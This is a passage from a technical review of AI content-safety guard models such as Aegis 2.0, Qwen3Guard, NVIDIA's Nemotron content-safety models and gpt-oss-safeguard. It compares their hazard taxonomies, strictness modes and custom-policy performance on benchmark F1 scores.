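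This method finds content near the boundary between safe and unsafe, whereas Needs Caution in Aegis depends on people agreeing that they can't judge an item. The two labels need not cover the same messages. Still, the largest Qwen3Guard model shows the same reversal as the Aegis 1.0 models:

| Test set (F1 on prompts) | Aegis 1.0, defensive | Aegis 1.0, permissive | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose |
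|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.689 | 0.828 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.914 | 0.760 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.861 | 0.825 |

A different team found the same pattern with a different model and labelling method, which is good evidence that the datasets themselves differ in strictness. The gap between the modes is also much smaller on Aegis 2.0 than on Aegis 1.0. For chatbot replies in Aegis 2.0, the two modes are almost tied, at 0.861 and 0.864. The gap may be smaller because the Aegis 2.0 test labels count Needs Caution as safe.

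The Qwen team suggests that labels differ more between datasets for prompts than for replies because some developers let borderline prompts through and rely on the chatbot to answer safely, while others block them. By the same reasoning, treating Needs Caution prompts as safe is less risky in a product that also checks replies.

The middle label helps less than Qwen's headline average suggests. The 8B model's average F1 of 0.900 on English prompts uses whichever mode scored better on each test set. Using either mode on every test set gives an average of about 0.86, slightly below the 0.870 of a competing model, PolyGuard-Qwen. An operator who knows how strict its own policy is can reasonably choose a mode in advance, but won't have test scores to guide that choice in every new situation.

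The Qwen3Guard team also compared versions of its 4B model with and without the controversial label. The label raised F1 from 0.702 to 0.802 on OpenAI's dataset in loose mode, and from 0.861 to 0.909 on Aegis 1.0 in strict mode. But on Aegis 2.0 prompts, the version without the label scored 0.866, while the version with it scored 0.860 in strict mode and 0.813 in loose mode. A middle label seems to help most when a guard model has to match a policy much stricter or looser than its default, and Aegis 2.0's labels are apparently close to Qwen3Guard's default.

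*FlexGuard* (2026) replaces the middle label with a risk score from 0 to 100, and the operator chooses the score at which messages count as unsafe. This allows many levels of strictness instead of two. The paper reports that existing guard models perform substantially worse when the required strictness changes, even with a threshold tuned for each level. Adjusting an ordinary guard model's threshold may therefore not fully replace separate permissive and defensive versions.

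## Can the taxonomy take in new risks, and how good is the evidence?

The Needs Caution label lets developers change how strict a guard model is, but changing which hazards it checks for requires extending the taxonomy. The team that created the taxonomy can add categories when annotators find unsafe content that it doesn't cover, or a user can write a new category into the prompt of a guard model that is already trained. Ghosh and colleagues claim that Aegis 2.0 supports both methods, but their evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract and conclusion suggest.

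### Adding categories through annotation

Annotators who choose Other either pick from a set of extra categories not yet in the taxonomy or describe the hazard in their own words, and they explain their choice. The team later standardizes these entries into named categories. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this procedure lets them discover hazards without defining every one in advance and helps them deal with gaps in the annotation guidelines.

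This is a sensible way to build a list, because a written description can identify what is missing and a bare "Other" label can't. But annotators could also choose from a ready-made set, so the team may have suggested some of the nine fine-grained categories itself. The paper doesn't say which categories were in that set, how many entries were free text, or how the team grouped them. Aegis 1.0 already listed eight of the nine, so the later annotation can have produced at most one new category, Manipulation.

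The extra categories also have few examples. Ghosh and colleagues say the Other label in Aegis 1.0 has revealed at least nine more categories, "albeit these categories are sparse". If the 132 Other labels were spread evenly across nine categories, each would have fewer than 15. In Aegis 2.0, Malware is still near the bottom of the distribution. A dozen examples may be enough to justify a new category, but they are few for training or testing a guard model.

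Annotators can also only find hazards that appear in the prompts they read. The Aegis 2.0 prompts came from four existing collections, so a kind of misuse that emerged later would go unnoticed until someone collected new prompts. Retraining the guard model takes only about 15 minutes per pass through the data on eight GPUs, but the annotation project took months. The guard model can't replace the annotators in identifying new hazards, because it can output "Other" but its output format has no field for describing the hazard.

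### Do the nine categories improve detection?

Ghosh and colleagues also claim that the nine extra categories make their guard model better at telling safe content from unsafe. They trained one version with all the category names in its prompt and another with only the core names plus Other and Needs Caution. Both versions were trained on the same examples, with the same safe/unsafe labels. They then repeated the comparison after adding the 5,200 synthetic refusals to the training data. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three training runs. XSTest was originally designed to find overcautious chatbots.

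| Test | Core only | Core plus nine | Core only, with refusals | Core plus nine, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, prompts | 0.789 | 0.759 | 0.780 | 0.770 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.819 | 0.821 |
| WildGuard, replies | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.766 | 0.757 |
| XSTest, replies | 0.789 | 0.847 | 0.886 | 0.883 |
| Average | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.813 | 0.808 |

Without the refusals, listing the nine categories raises the average from 0.787 to 0.803. Nearly all of this gain comes from XSTest, since the differences on the other three tests almost cancel out. With the refusals, the longer list no longer has an advantage. The core-only version scores 0.813 against 0.808, a gap too small to favor either prompt.

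The team attributes the original gain to risks in the WildGuard data that the core categories don't cover, such as phishing, malware and unauthorized advice. If so, the longer list should help most on the two WildGuard tests. It helps there by almost 0.02 without the refusals, but with them the difference is 0.002 on prompts and the core-only version does better on replies.

In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that adding refusals can make up for "some" of the difference, but it makes up for all of it. They don't mention this in the conclusion, where they write that the experiments show improved performance when the fine-grained categories are included. They also treat the result as evidence that free-text annotation is beneficial, which the experiment didn't test. The team trained both versions on the items that annotators had marked Other, and only the category names differed.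 To test free-text annotation, they would have needed a version trained without those items, or with labels from annotators who had no Other option.

The nine names can still help a developer explain why a message was blocked, even if they don't improve detection.

### Adding a category to a trained model

Because a guard model's taxonomy is included in its prompt, a developer can add a new category there without waiting for annotators. However, the new text may have little effect if the model relies mostly on what it learned in training about what "unsafe" usually means.

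Ghosh and colleagues try to reduce this risk with topic-following data from CantTalkAboutThis, a dataset that four of them helped create. It has 1,080 dialogues across nine domains. Each dialogue begins with detailed instructions for a chatbot's task, such as helping someone book an eye exam, and includes some user messages that stray from that task. In a dialogue about closing a bank account, for example, the user asks about the latest trends in digital payments. The question is harmless, so a model can only learn to reject it by reading the instructions. They hope that a model trained this way will also read a new safety rule and apply it.

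To test this, the team wrote rules for financial, legal and medical advice and generated prompts that break or follow them. The rule for medical advice prohibits diagnosing individuals but allows general information about conditions and treatments. A fourth new category covers NSFW ("not safe for work") requests to image generators. In separate experiments, the team tried the guard models as filters for image prompts, using an internal dataset and part of HEIM, a benchmark for image generators.

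| Test (F1 on unsafe prompts) | Without topic-following data | With topic-following data |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| NSFW image prompts | 0.699 | 0.772 |
| Image prompts, internal dataset | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Image prompts, HEIM subset | 0.318 | 0.613 |

Scores rise by 0.015 to 0.073 on each of the four new categories. In the separate image experiments, the score falls from 0.902 to 0.844 on the internal dataset of 1,860 prompts, which includes safe ones, but nearly doubles on the HEIM subset.

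One likely reason is that the model trained with topic-following data flags more prompts. The team chose HEIM prompts that tend to produce nudity, so probably all of them count as unsafe and the model can't raise a false alarm on them. If so, the F1 scores imply that the share of unsafe prompts caught rose from about 19% to 44%. On the internal dataset, the paper also reports an F1 averaged over safe and unsafe prompts, which fell more, from 0.896 to 0.807. This implies that F1 on safe prompts alone fell from about 0.89 to 0.77, which fits with more false alarms.

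### How new were the new categories?

"Unauthorized Advice" was already one of the nine fine-grained categories, and financial, legal and medical advice are its usual examples. The model had therefore probably seen similar requests labeled unsafe, even if its prompt didn't use that name. The NSFW rule covers graphic violence, explicit sexual content and sexual descriptions of minors, all of which overlap with core categories. The new part is mostly the form of the request, which is a description of a picture. A better test would use a hazard that Aegis doesn't list, such as defamation.

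The design has other weaknesses. The advice prompts are synthetic, and the team doesn't report how many there are, so it is hard to know whether a gain of 0.015 means anything. The team also doesn't report scores without the new rule in the prompt, so a high score could mean that the model applied the rule or that it would have flagged the message anyway.

The two models seem to differ in prompt format as well as training data. The team trained the topic-following model with the long prompt, whose written rules resemble topic-following instructions, while the comparison model apparently learned from a list of category names. The new categories came with written rules, so the topic-following model may have done better partly because it had been trained on prompts with such rules. On the four standard tests, a model trained with written rules but no topic-following data averaged 0.812, against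 0.816 for the model trained with both. Topic-following data may therefore add little when the prompt format is the same, although nobody has reported that comparison for the new categories.

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, three of the Aegis 2.0 authors (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) later tried the model on two custom-policy tests that other researchers had built. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, financial advice, tax advice and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. CoSA has policies that can contradict ordinary safety rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film script.

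The Aegis 2.0 model scored 0.874 on DynaGuardrail, well above the 0.746 of Llama 3.1 8B, the general model it was built from. But on CoSA it scored 0.800, slightly below Llama's 0.822. Safety training seems to have helped the model enforce extra restrictions, but not permit things it had learned to block. Developers often need a model that can do both. For example, a crime writer's assistant has to allow violence that a school's chatbot should block.

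Sreedhar and colleagues got better results by training models to reason before answering. A model trained on Aegis 2.0 with written reasoning scored 0.872 on DynaGuardrail and 0.848 on CoSA. A model trained the same way on WildGuard's data, which has no hazard category labels, scored 0.876 and 0.882. So the ability to follow a new policy doesn't seem to depend on learning the Aegis taxonomy.

### NVIDIA's later guard models

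NVIDIA has since made custom policies a main feature of its guard models but has changed the standard list of risks very little. It trained its November 2025 reasoning guard model, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, on the Aegis 2.0 and CantTalkAboutThis datasets, along with short explanations that another model wrote. A developer can replace the standard list with a rule such as "The AI assistant should not provide financial investment advice or stock recommendations."

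The standard prompt that NVIDIA published for this model omits Other, leaving 22 of the 23 categories. Other served no purpose as an output label because the model returns only "harmful" or "unharmful". But without it, the prompt no longer includes an instruction to look for severe hazards outside the list, although broad categories such as Illegal Activity and Immoral/Unethical would cover many of them.

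NVIDIA warns that performance may degrade on "very specific custom safety policies" and advises developers to run their own tests first. It also says results depend on how closely a policy matches the model's training data. The Aegis 2.0 abstract is much less cautious, saying that topic-following data enables guard models to "generalize to new risk categories defined during inference".

In 2026, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Content Safety, which accepts images and, according to NVIDIA, uses the same taxonomy as the earlier 8B guard model. Its successor, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, combines image moderation with the reasoning guard's custom policies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives the example of a user asking which supplements might lower their cholesterol. This request would be classified as unsafe under the standard taxonomy, but as safe under a custom policy that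 allows general health advice.

According to the model card, the standard taxonomy is the same as in Aegis 2.0. But the default prompt that Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) print in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* has 24 entries. It restores Other and adds Economic Harm, which covers financial fraud, predatory lending and market manipulation. Economic Harm is the only hazard NVIDIA has added to the standard list since Aegis 2.0, and NVIDIA had dropped it after Aegis 1.0. Singh and colleagues say they added it to fill a gap in coverage, and don't mention annotators' notes.

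Developers can supply their own written policy or their own list of category names, but not both. Either one replaces the standard list, so a developer who wanted to add defamation to NVIDIA's categories would have to include the existing categories in the new list or policy too.

Singh and colleagues tested the custom-policy mode with and without reasoning, and compared it with IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3:

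| Custom policy (F1) | Nemotron 3.5, direct | Nemotron 3.5, reasoning | Granite Guardian 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuardrail: safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| DynaGuardrail: finance | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DynaGuardrail: tax | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| DynaGuardrail: prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| CoSA: game development | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| CoSA: public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
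| CoSA: Arab book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| CoSA: language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CoSA: film production | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Nemotron 3.5 averages 0.85 with or without reasoning, against 0.83 for Granite Guardian. Reasoning helps a lot with the game-development policy but hurts about as much with film production, so developers can't assume that the slower mode is more accurate. Without reasoning, the model averages about 0.88 on DynaGuardrail and 0.82 on CoSA, only slightly above the Aegis 2.0 model's 2025 scores. This is still progress, because Nemotron 3.5 has half as many parameters and also handles images, but it probably isn't much better at following unfamiliar policies. Finance and tax are again close to the Unauthorized Advice category, and the topic-following data also covers finance.

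### Guard models that rely on the user's policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take the idea further because they are designed to apply whatever policy the user provides. In a test of professional requests to AI agents, *SafePro* (2026) gave the 20-billion-parameter version a policy matching the test's definition of unsafe. Even then, it detected only 50.5% of the unsafe instructions, though Qwen3Guard, which used its fixed categories, detected 10.9%. The two models differ in other ways, including their use of reasoning, so the policy may not explain the whole gap.

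Longer policies are harder still. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies and asked models to list every rule each conversation broke. At the easiest level, the rules are independent. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrites the policy in invented terms so that models can't rely on prior knowledge about safety.

The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard gave exactly the right list of broken rules in 38.6% of cases at the easiest level, 2.0% at the next and 0.2% at the hardest. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did so in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. This test is much stricter than F1 on a safe/unsafe verdict, because a typical conversation breaks about six rules and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. But real policies often have exceptions, as the Aegis rule on drugs does.

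When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard's score at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model can therefore apply many of the rules but struggles to work through a whole policy. Developers could split up their own policies the same way, but a policy at that level has 29 rules on average, so each conversation would need about 29 checks. At the hardest level, this method gave the right list in only 8.0% of cases.

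Training on more policies may not solve the problem. *UniGuard* (2026) describes adding policies from one benchmark's training set to the training data of a small guard model. The model's score on that benchmark's test set rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on two other benchmarks barely improved. Topic-following data could have the same limitation and help mainly with policies that resemble the training dialogues.
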